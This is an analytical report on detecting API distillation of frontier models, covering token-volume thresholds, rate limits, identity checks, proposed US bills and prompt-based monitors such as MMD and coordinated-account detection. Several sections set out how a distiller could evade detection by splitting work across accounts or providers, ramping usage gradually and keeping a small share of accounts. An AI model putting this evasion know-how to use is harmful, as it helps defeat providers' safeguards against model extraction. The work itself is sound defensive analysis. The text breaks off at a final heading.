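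The group looks like a much smaller customer if only some of its accounts are linked. A tenth of the accounts would use 3 billion tokens a day, slightly less than the heavy customer. Thirty-five accounts would use 0.3 billion a day, and more than 1,500 of Google's customers use at least that much.

A group of accounts may not correspond to exactly one laboratory either. Anthropic found that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and that some accounts in the second also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

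A linked group can be large for reasons other than distillation. Anthropic also banned an operator that ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as real people. The apps used many throwaway accounts and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 170,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 exchanges a day in Zhipu's campaign.

Alibaba's peak of 30 billion tokens a day is 0.07% of the daily traffic on an API the size of Google's. That API's daily traffic grew by about 14 trillion tokens between the second- and third-quarter results, an average increase of roughly 150 billion tokens each day. At that rate, normal growth adds the equivalent of Alibaba's peak about every five hours.

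Anthropic doesn't publish token totals, but a comparison based on revenue gives a similar result. If Claude wrote 1.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba, the highest of the earlier estimates, the output would cost $72 million at $40 per million tokens. That is about 0.5% of the roughly $13.4 billion Anthropic took in from May to July. The true share was probably lower, since Opus models cost less than Fable.

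EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke any of Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue over nine months. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, over twenty times the estimate for Alibaba.

The more accounts a distiller has, the less each one stands out. The next table shows how many accounts it would need to keep each one at 10 million tokens a day, close to Alibaba's average, or at 548 million a day, the Claude Code developer's volume.

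| Workload | 10 million a day, 30 days | 10 million a day, 90 days | 548 million a day, 30 days | 548 million a day, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | 100 | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | 1,300 | 440 | 25 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 12,700 | 4,200 | 230 | 77 |

Proxy resellers already operate on this scale, judging by the almost 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter, although many of those were probably short-lived.

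### How much the assumptions matter

**Tokens per exchange.** At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's peak falls to 6 billion tokens a day, and about 310 of Google's customers use at least that much. At 25,000, it rises to 75 billion, and about 70 customers do, so in both cases the campaign is one of many large customers. It would reach 1.4 trillion a day, about 3% of Google's API volume, only at the 480,000 tokens per request in the Claude Code log, and almost all of that would be cached input.

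**Cached input and output.** Assumptions about how much of each workload is cached input or output matter far more. The table compares the 30-billion-token Olmo workload with four customers that each use 100 billion tokens a month, each for a different kind of work. It assumes that 94% of the Olmo tokens are output, as in OpenAI's sample record of a reasoning request, and that none are cached.

| What the customer does | All tokens | Without cached input | Output only |
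|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, as in the Claude Code log | 30% | 36 times | 220 times |
| Coding agents, as used by the 43 developers | 30% | 7 times | 80 times |
| Short requests without caching | 30% | 30% | 1.1 times |
| Long answers to short prompts | 30% | 30% | 35% |

A distiller who collects reasoning traces therefore stands out sharply among customers who run coding agents, if the monitor counts output tokens. Even s1K's 0.3 billion tokens, nearly all output, would match the output that a 100-billion-token agent customer generates in a month. Among customers who generate documents or synthetic test data, the same workload looks normal whichever tokens the monitor counts.

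Agent distillation is harder to distinguish from heavy customer use by leaving out cached tokens, because most of its tokens are cached too. At the 17,000 raw tokens per call estimated for OpenThoughts-Agent, Alibaba's campaign came to about 850 billion tokens a month, 8.5 times as many as the heavy customer. Without the text that Claude had already processed, the campaign comes to 54 billion tokens a month and a customer like the 43 developers to 4.5 billion, which raises the ratio only to 12.

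OpenRouter's models may have generated about 5 trillion output tokens in October, assuming as before that 2% of non-agent traffic was output. The Olmo workload would be 0.6% of that, compared with 0.004% of all tokens. A 0.6% increase in output would still be hard to see on a service whose total traffic rose by 37% that month.

If the model's reasoning is hidden, the distiller can keep only the visible answers, which were about a seventh of the output in OpenAI's sample record. A set with 20 billion visible tokens would then take about 220 billion tokens, or two months of the heavy customer's use instead of nine days. One record is weak evidence for the ratio, but hidden reasoning clearly increases the number of tokens needed.

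### Which workloads stand out

s1K does not stand out by total tokens. A developer could collect it in an afternoon from one account and still use far fewer tokens than a large company does.

The Olmo workload stands out only in particular circumstances, such as when a new account with no history collects everything in a day. A company with an established account could spread the work over a month and use fewer tokens than about 900 of Google's customers. Yet a dataset of this size is large enough for the whole SFT stage of a competitive open model, and OpenThoughts3 produced big gains with half as much data.

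The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would stand out on a single account, but no more than the usage of a few hundred other customers. Alibaba's campaign would stand out even among those customers. To hide a campaign that large, a distiller needs either thousands of accounts that the provider fails to connect or about 80 to 230 accounts that each look like an extremely heavy coding-agent user.

None of the four is a noticeable part of a large platform's total traffic when the distiller takes a month or more. In the Interconnects post, Lambert similarly says that the February campaigns are a very small part of all the synthetic data that developers generate through American APIs.

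### The effect of growth

The date of the comparison also matters, because ordinary use has grown quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues reported that OpenRouter was handling just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. By about June 2026, during the Alibaba campaign, OpenRouter expected to handle 28 trillion in a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 127 trillion for a week in September. The table compares Alibaba's peak of 30 billion tokens a day with these figures and Google's.

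| Date of the figures | Google's API a day | Alibaba's peak as a share | OpenRouter a day | Alibaba's peak as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 10 trillion | 0.3% | 1 trillion | 3% |
| Mid-2026 | 32 trillion | 0.09% | 4 trillion | 0.75% |
| September 2026 | unknown | unknown | 18 trillion | 0.17% |
| October and November 2026 | 46 trillion | 0.07% | 30 trillion | 0.1% |

Relative to OpenRouter's total, Alibaba looks less than a seventh as large if we use November's figure instead of one from the time of the campaign. Alibaba's rank among Google's customers also depends on the date. In October 2025, Google had nearly 150 customers using about a trillion tokens a year. If the curve had the same shape then, about 35 of them were as large as Alibaba at its peak, compared with 120 in July 2026.

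At the past year's pace, traffic doubles every five or six months on Google's API and every two and a half months on OpenRouter, so a token count that looks suspicious today will look ordinary within a year or two.

As API traffic grows, distillation becomes harder to spot by its output tokens, but more slowly than by its total tokens, because most of the new traffic comes from agents that reread text. On the assumptions used above, OpenRouter's total tokens grew about 25-fold between November 2025 and October 2026, while its output tokens grew only eight- to tenfold.

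Traffic on likely teacher models may have grown even more slowly. Yicai Global reports 21.8 trillion tokens for leading American models in the September week. The figure for the November week is 19.2 trillion, although OpenRouter's total rose by 65% in between. The two figures may cover different models, and weekly usage fluctuates. According to Yicai Global, the November figure was almost 30% higher than the previous week's, which is an increase of about 4.4 trillion tokens. This one-week increase for three American models on one aggregator was larger than the whole Alibaba campaign would have been at 25,000 tokens per exchange.

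## Where a volume threshold could be set, and whom it would flag

Providers already limit how much an account can use, but the published limits are high enough that a customer in Anthropic's top standard tier could buy 20 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 in about four months without negotiating a contract. A threshold low enough to catch an Olmo-sized workload collected in a single month would also flag about 1,000 legitimate customers on an API like Google's. If five distillers also exceeded it, only about one in 200 flagged accounts would belong to a distiller.

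### The limits that already exist

Providers set rate limits, which cap requests or tokens per minute, and spending caps, which limit the monthly bill. OpenAI explains its rate limits mainly as a way to share capacity among users. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also gives misuse as a reason.

Anthropic places customers in tiers according to their usage history and standing. New customers may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, then move up through Start, Build and Scale. The table shows the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 over a 30-day month, with output tokens priced at $40 per million.

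| Tier | Output limit per minute | Output in a month at that rate | Monthly spending cap | Output the cap would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 4.3 billion | $500 | 12.5 million |
| Build | 300,000 | 13 billion | $1,000 | 25 million |
| Scale | 800,000 | 35 billion | $200,000 | 5 billion |

The spending cap is much tighter than the rate limit in every tier. At the Scale rate limit, Fable could write 20 billion tokens in 17 days, but they would cost $800,000, which is four months of spending at the cap. Batch processing would cut this to two months, since it costs half the standard price according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*.

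Collecting the Olmo 3 set would take an estimated 30 billion tokens, including prompts and discarded answers. At full price, this would cost about $1.14 million and take almost six months. If the distiller could keep only the visible answers and not the hidden reasoning, the bill would be about seven times as high.

A customer who wants more than the Scale tier allows has to contact Anthropic's sales team. Customers on the Custom tier have no spending cap and arrange their limits with an account team. In effect, Anthropic already has a volume threshold at the Scale tier's cap of $200,000 a month. In April, over 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of $1 million a year, or $83,000 a month, so perhaps a few hundred were above that cap.

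A cap in dollars restricts a distiller more than a cap in raw tokens. At the price calculated earlier for the 43 developers' coding agents, $200,000 buys about 300 billion tokens, of which 1 billion are output. A distiller collecting long answers gets 5 billion tokens for the same money. Anthropic's rate limits have a similar effect because they count output separately and ignore input read from the cache.

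OpenAI's published limits are at least as generous. Future AGI's *OpenAI API rate limits* lists a $200,000 monthly spending limit for Tier 5, which customers can reach after paying OpenAI $1,000 in total. RapidDev's *GPT-5 API Rate Limits, Pricing & Performance* (2026) adds a 30-day wait and gives a price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. At that price, 20 billion output tokens would take three months under the spending limit. The rate limit hardly matters here either, since Willison's *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* put it at 40 million tokens a minute for GPT-5 in September 2025, or 1.7 trillion a month. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* explains that enterprise customers can buy more capacity through the sales team.

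In 2025, Google's top tier allowed 8 million tokens a minute for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 350 billion a month, according to Willison (2025). Anthropic's top published limit was 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute. Anthropic's Start tier now allows that much for most Claude models, and its Scale tier allows five times as much. A reporting threshold tied to the 2025 limits would now apply to the standard allowance of small customers.

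Even the smallest caps would allow a distiller to build a useful dataset. Reusing the 1,000 published s1K questions would require about 5 million tokens of answers, which would cost $200 at Fable's price, less than half the Start tier's monthly cap. The dataset would be less useful than the original s1K, however, because Fable's reasoning is hidden.

### What the US agencies ask providers to watch

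In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring how much a subscriber uses relative to the subscription price, whether a new account goes straight to maximum usage, and whether an account's throughput is on the scale of an enterprise. They give no number for any of these. Each measure compares an account's usage with what the provider would expect from that account, because a fixed total would mostly flag large companies.

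The first indicator is the ratio between what an account's tokens would cost at API prices and what its subscription costs. A subscription has a flat price, so a laboratory can save money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among its developers, as the agencies say Chinese companies do. The developer in the Claude Code log used tokens worth about $4,700 at Fable 5.2's API prices in four weeks. If a plan costs $200 a month, that is over 20 times its price, and ten people sharing the account at that pace would bring the ratio to over 200. A provider could set a threshold between these two ratios, but it would miss a distiller who used each account only as much as one developer would. The ratio also can't identify distillers on the ordinary API, because they pay for every token.

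The second indicator is how quickly an account's usage grows. A company usually tests a model on a small scale before moving its product to it, whereas a distiller with a finished list of prompts can start at full speed. But the distiller loses little by imitating the company, since an account that increases its usage steadily from zero to its limit over 30 days still gets half the tokens it could have had that month. An account bought from a reseller may also already have a suitable usage history.

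Anthropic's "ramp limit" restricts sudden growth by letting an organisation's usage of a model exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute. If that amount were 1% of the rate limit, which is a guess, a customer could still go from no usage to the full rate limit in under two hours. The ramp limit protects capacity and does not apply to batch requests, which are the obvious choice for a distiller who can wait for answers.

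Enterprise-scale throughput looks more like an absolute total, but it is suspicious only in an account that doesn't belong to an enterprise, so using it as an indicator requires knowing who the customer is. Google has more than 2,000 customers that use over 100 billion tokens a year, but the same traffic from a personal account registered last week would be odd.

The agencies' advisory also describes thousands to millions of queries on one topic as "far exceeding legitimate use", according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Millions of queries would be unusual for many customers, but a labelling job can easily take thousands of requests, and a large one can take millions.

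### Identity checks and proposed laws

OpenAI's identity checks depend on which models a customer wants to use, not on how much the customer spends. Organisations may have to provide business-registration or tax records and undergo a risk screening. Individuals need a government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. A distiller who wants 100 verified accounts therefore needs 100 people willing to verify one each, or a reseller who has found them.

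Anthropic introduced passport-and-selfie checks in April 2026, according to *KYC in the LLM Era*, a post by Didit, which sells such checks. If that date is right, the checks did not prevent Alibaba's campaign, which used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June and continued into July. The checks may not have applied to all of those accounts.

The first proposals for government rules covered chips and cloud computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power identify their customers as banks do. GZERO Media (2024) reported that in February 2024 the Biden administration was planning such rules for AI companies. According to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a rule of this kind for cloud providers could extend to companies that sell access to models. VOVE ID sells identity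 checks and would gain from that broad reading.

The main bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying to build or improve another model by someone who evades access or identity controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries, among other circumstances. The definition sets no numerical threshold and exempts training that the model's owner permits, so a customer whose contract allows distillation could use any number of tokens.

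That definition also doesn't require a provider to check anyone's identity. The bill would have the government identify attackers and the networks that supply them with accounts, publish a list, and consider sanctions. Providers could report attacks voluntarily. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. It could include a usage threshold in the standards, but providers would be free to ignore it.

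### How many flags would be right

Suppose a threshold flags 1,000 legitimate customers and five distillers. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000 + 5} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Heavy use is weak evidence of distillation when distillers are rare among heavy users, even if every distiller is a heavy user (the base-rate problem). For a flagged customer to have an even chance of being a distiller, the provider would need a second test that flags distillers at 200 times the rate it flags legitimate customers.

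From the curve fitted earlier to Google's two customer counts, we can roughly estimate that 1,000 customers use more than 26 billion tokens a month. A threshold at that level would be slightly below the 30 billion estimated for the Olmo workload. The next table raises and lowers the threshold by factors of ten. The numbers of distillers in it are assumptions, chosen to rise as the threshold falls.

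| Threshold, tokens a month | Legitimate customers above it | Distillers above it (assumed) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 26 billion | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2.6 billion | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 260 million | 16,000 | 20 | 0.12% |

The lowest threshold would narrowly catch the 0.3 billion tokens used to build s1K, if the developer collected them from one account in a month. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold from 26 billion tokens catches four times as many distillers in this example but flags 16 times as many customers. Raising it tenfold instead improves accuracy slightly but misses the Olmo workload.

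Only the middle of the curve is based on data, and the lowest row is the least certain, though spending by Anthropic's customers suggests it is at least plausible. More than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000, enough for about 3 billion tokens, or 250 million a month over a year, even if they bought only long answers.

The calculation changes when one distiller has thousands of accounts. On its peak day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts averaged 8.6 million tokens each, almost exactly the daily equivalent of the lowest threshold. If half the accounts were above it, the provider would flag 1,750 of them along with 16,000 legitimate customers, so about one flag in ten would be correct. Each correct flag would remove only about 1/3,500 of the campaign. Resellers also replace banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation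 Campaigns* (2026).

Providers would also need a lower threshold to flag a distiller who splits the work among them. If a distiller collected the Olmo workload in equal parts from four providers in a month, each would see 7.5 billion tokens, and about 2,100 customers on an API like Google's use at least that much. Providers could combine their counts, but uncertainty about antitrust law makes them cautious about sharing information on distillation, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains. IAPS wants Congress to have the government investigate such legal barriers.

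Any fixed threshold will also flag more customers each year. If every customer's usage quadrupled, as Google's total roughly did in the past year, the number of customers using more than 26 billion tokens a month would rise from 1,000 to about 2,300. The provider would have to keep raising the threshold, and each time it did, a distiller could use more tokens without being flagged.

### What a review costs

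The provider's direct cost is modest. If each review takes an analyst two hours at $100 an hour (both figures are guesses), reviewing 1,005 accounts costs about $200,000, or $40,000 for each distiller found. At the lowest threshold in the table, the reviews would cost $3.2 million, or $160,000 per distiller. Anthropic, with $17 billion in revenue in a quarter, could afford either. The provider could also skip customers it had already cleared, though a cleared account might later change hands.

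Suspending an account during a review would cost far more than the analyst's time. According to RapidDev, OpenAI takes three to ten business days to answer a request for a higher limit. If a volume review took ten business days, a suspended customer that spends $200,000 a month would be without the model for two weeks. The provider would lose about $93,000 in revenue, over 400 times the assumed cost of the analyst's time. The customer might lose much more if its product depended on the model.

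If the provider instead leaves the account running during the review, a distiller in the Scale tier could spend the whole monthly cap before the decision and collect 5 billion output tokens from Fable. That is a quarter as many tokens as in the Olmo set and far more than in s1K.

Mistakes are also hard to correct when the provider won't explain them. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described long-standing top-tier customer says they showed valid ID and were still refused, with no reason given and no second attempt allowed. This is one person's account of an identity check, but a volume review could go wrong in the same way. The provider has a reason to keep its explanation short, because details would help distillers avoid the next flag.

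The agencies suggest that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by making the reasoning shallower, instead of suspending them. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers, and that heuristics can easily confuse a distillation campaign with a large company's work or a benchmarking project. If volume alone triggered the response, the provider in the first example would degrade service for 1,000 paying customers, without their knowledge, to hinder five distillers.

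### Whether a threshold is worth having

Volume thresholds have the advantages of being inexpensive to apply and not requiring the provider to read customers' prompts. An auditor can also use billing records to check that the provider applied the threshold, whereas a rule about suspicious prompts would be much harder to audit. The US agencies recommend rate limiting along with their three indicators. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes that NIST develop standards for limiting abusive API activity as well as for detecting extraction.

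Thresholds also limit how much one account can collect. Claude wrote an estimated 0.1 to 1.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba from May to July. At Fable's output price and the Scale cap, that would have taken between 7 and 120 accounts. Alibaba had thousands, but not necessarily because volume limits forced it to split the work. Anthropic doesn't serve China, so Alibaba needed resellers' accounts anyway, and it had to replace any that Anthropic banned.

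Splitting the work across accounts should raise the distiller's costs, though the increase may be small. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that distillation lets other countries stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5% to 10% of the spending. If that is right, making distillation more expensive would reduce the incentive to do it. Keeping the Olmo workload under 10 million tokens per account per day for a month takes 100 accounts. At an invented price of $100 per verified account, they would add $10,000 to a bill of about $1.1 million. SecureWorld reports that proxy resellers charge a fraction of official prices, so a distiller who uses them may pay less in total than an honest customer.

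Lambert makes the broadest case against relying on such limits, arguing in the Interconnects post that fully restricting distillation through distributed access seems almost impossible and that limiting chip sales would have much more effect. A laboratory that thought its model too valuable to risk could offer it only inside its own products, but Lambert expects no leading company to give up its API soon. Volume is also a crude measure, as he points out. The $200 set of reasoning traces is far below any threshold a provider could use, while a labelling job of no use to a rival laboratory can far exceed it.

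Just Security reports that industry groups worry about compliance costs for cloud providers under the House bill, and considers those concerns legitimate. Maldonado, who supports the bill with changes, would base it on deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, because terms of service differ between companies and often forbid harmless conduct. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence before naming an organisation, and to create safe harbours for academic research and security testing. These suggestions concern sanctions, and a mistaken sanction does much more damage than a provider's review. If only one flag in 200 were correct, volume would be far too weak as evidence for putting an organisation on a public list.

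The objections are weaker if crossing the threshold only requires a provider to find out who its customer is. The Scale cap already works roughly this way. Because it applies to spending, it restricts a distiller collecting long answers much more than a coding company using the same number of raw tokens. Most firms above the cap also expect to deal with a sales team. A regulator could require identity checks at that level without asking providers to treat heavy use as a sign of wrongdoing. A distiller could still stay below the cap by spreading the Olmo workload across six accounts for a month or running it on one account for half a year, so the threshold would only work on customers whose accounts the provider had linked.

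## Signals other than volume

Anthropic traced the known campaigns mainly through repeated prompts, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata that linked their accounts. It now bans many distillation accounts within two hours. In controlled tests, monitors that compare prompts across many accounts caught simple campaigns far too small for any volume threshold to detect. But the monitors flagged ordinary evaluation runs about as often, and they stopped working when the distiller held only a small share of the accounts.

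### What gave the known campaigns away

In February, Anthropic said that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and used the same payment methods. It also said it kept seeing prompts like one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning. Many companies could send that prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request.

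Request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of Xiaomi's requests began just as a free trial of its own model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations for distillation.

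Metadata is more useful for linking accounts than for showing what they are used for. In a separate case in the September report, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them was drafting a grant application for virus research. A provider that finds such a reseller still has to read the prompts to tell whether any of the reseller's customers is a distiller.

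All of this evidence comes from campaigns that Anthropic caught. If other distillers left fewer traces, the list of signals makes distillation look easier to detect than it is.

### How fast and how accurately Anthropic acts

Anthropic also uses classifiers, models that recognise requests designed to extract Claude's reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of starting an attack. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "often in less than two hours". Both sources give a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

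Banning accounts after two hours makes a large dataset much harder to collect. On Alibaba's peak day, its accounts averaged about 72 exchanges each in two hours. At that pace, a distiller whose accounts each lasted two hours would need about 17,000 of them to collect as many answers as OpenThoughts3 contains. A single account might still collect a small dataset in that time. s1K contains only about 5 million tokens, and an account in Anthropic's Start tier could receive up to 12 million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 in two hours, including hidden reasoning.

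The 0.1% false-positive rate is probably per request, because the classifier blocks requests one at a time. At that rate, the developer in the Claude Code log, who made about 1,140 requests a day, would have about one blocked by mistake every day. Anthropic presumably requires more than one flag, then, before it bans an account.

If Anthropic's classifier errs as rarely on whole accounts, it is much better evidence than volume. In the earlier example of a volume threshold, the provider needed a second test that flags distillers at 200 times the rate it flags legitimate customers. A test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would need to catch only 20% of distillers to do that, as long as legitimate heavy users don't trigger it more often than other customers.

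Anthropic reported a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data, which suggests that the classifier does better than 20%. But the classifier cannot account for the whole fall, because Anthropic has also restricted which accounts and models can reuse Claude's reasoning. No one outside Anthropic has confirmed the fall.

The defences also burden legitimate customers. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges blocking a very small share of legitimate requests, and that since 24 September it has charged for requests its most accurate safeguards block. Some developers have had to update their software. Anthropic tightens usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Because it bases these tighter limits on what the accounts ask, it avoids flagging customers merely for being large.

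### Comparing a batch of prompts with past traffic

Anthropic doesn't publish how its detectors work, but researchers have published tests of similar ideas. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) proposes a method that needs no examples of attacks. It compares a batch of 1,500 recent prompts, from one account or many, with a sample of the provider's past traffic.

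A small language model first turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The method then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the new batch $X$ and a past batch $Y$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ is the similarity of two prompts, and a bar means the average over all pairs. If the new batch resembles past traffic, prompts are about as similar across the two batches as within each, and the result is close to zero. If the new batch has many prompts on one narrow subject, the first term and the result both rise. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another.

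Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of attack prompts and ordinary prompts. They compared it with several older methods, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, which scores each prompt by how far it is from the average of ordinary traffic.

| Share of attack prompts in the batch | Batches flagged by MMD | Batches flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
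| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a 10% share, the batch contains only 150 attack prompts, far too few to trigger a volume threshold. Detection still requires a large batch. In a test on five of the combinations, MMD caught 93.6% of batches with a 10% share when they held 1,500 prompts, but only 4.8% when they held 100.

Even the 5% share is much higher than a distiller's share of a whole platform, which was about 0.07% for Alibaba's peak on an API the size of Google's. A provider would therefore have to apply the test to single accounts or suspicious groups, not to all its traffic.

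The prompts in these experiments were probably easier to separate than those on a real API. In several combinations, the ordinary prompts came from a single collection, such as film reviews, while the attack prompts came from Wikipedia text. Prompts from real customers vary much more from one customer to another. A shop that uses the API to label its products sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, and a batch of them would probably look as unusual as an attack.

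Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied the same kind of test to whole weeks of real chat traffic. The test detected a campaign of generated maths problems in 60% of weeks, but it also raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had set it to allow only 1%. One likely reason is that ordinary users' topics change from week to week.

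### Finding a group among ordinary users

Khilar's own monitor addresses a harder case, in which the provider has no payment or network data connecting the distiller's accounts and each account looks like an ordinary user's. The monitor has to find the group of accounts from the prompts alone.

The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised IP address as an account. The development data covered about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used for any design choice.

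Each test replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 belonging to a simulated distiller. Each of these accounts sent as many prompts as a typical user did that week. The total was about 1,640 prompts a week, or 33 per account, so the campaign could not be detected from its volume.

The monitor first summarises the topics of each account's prompts and compares them with all traffic from the previous four weeks, which cancels out slow changes in what people ask about. It then looks for accounts that depart from the usual mix in the same direction. Finally, it scores the most coherent group it finds and raises an alarm if that group scores higher than almost any group in past weeks.

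Khilar tested three versions on the 17 weeks. The two-scale test picks the group that dominates the overall pattern. Hollowed selection uses only the direction that accounts share, not how unusual each account is by itself. Multi-outlier selection checks up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The table gives their results for a campaign that sent problems from MetaMathQA, a dataset of generated maths questions, and for a harmless evaluation in which a customer runs a model on a standard maths test.

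| Version | False alarms | Distillation campaign caught | Evaluation from 10 accounts flagged | Evaluation from 3 accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught the maths campaign in at most 1% of the development weeks. This is unsurprising, because no single account did anything unusual. Khilar did not repeat the comparison on the later weeks.

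When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the distiller, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the distiller's accounts. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban few other customers but leave most of the distiller's accounts active.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the table suggests, because 17 weeks is a small sample. Khilar notes that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would rule out only rates above about 12%. The rate is also per group of accounts, and the main tests used groups of 64 to 252. A provider that divided a million accounts into groups of 250 would have 4,000 groups to check, and a 2% rate would produce 80 false alarms a week.

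### The most coordinated ordinary group

Ordinary users also coordinate, usually without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Any search for unusually similar accounts will find some group like this. Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. The monitor can catch a campaign only if

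$$\psi_{\text{campaign}} > B_\alpha,$$

where $\psi$ is the monitor's score for a group and $B_\alpha$ is the level that the most distinctive ordinary group exceeds in only a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive ordinary group does in 99% of weeks.

The barrier depends on the provider's own customers, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. It also changes over time. Khilar compared coordination among ordinary accounts with coordination in the same data after shuffling. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so an alarm level based on the first period could be wrong for the second.

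Evaluation runs are the ordinary use that providers will find hardest to tell apart from distillation. Both involve several accounts working through a set of maths problems, and the two-scale test detects any coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason for it. The test flagged evaluation runs slightly more often than it caught distillation. Khilar had designed it to recognise machine-generated data, but in the development weeks it caught a campaign of human-written questions more often than one of generated questions.

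Khilar also derives an upper limit on detection. If an ordinary group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, a monitor with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ can detect the campaign in at most $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. For example, if customers run model evaluations that look like the campaign in half of all weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can detect the campaign in at most 2% of weeks. Such evaluations are presumably rarer in WildChat, which records people chatting, than on an API where companies compare models all the time. The low false-alarm rates in the table may therefore not hold for such an API.

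The distiller's share of accounts was also unrealistically high. In the development weeks, its 50 accounts were 14% to 50% of those the monitor examined. Among 100,000 accounts, they would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that caught most campaigns with few false alarms when the distiller's share was 2.5% or lower. The 3,500 accounts Alibaba used at its peak would exceed 2.5% only on a service with fewer than 140,000 active accounts.

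In larger simulated populations, the distiller's accounts still stood out as a group, but the two-scale test no longer picked the right accounts to score. Payment records and metadata could help by identifying some of the distiller's accounts first. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the distiller's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the total, although this test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and could choose the alarm level with hindsight.

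### How much a distiller learns before the alarm

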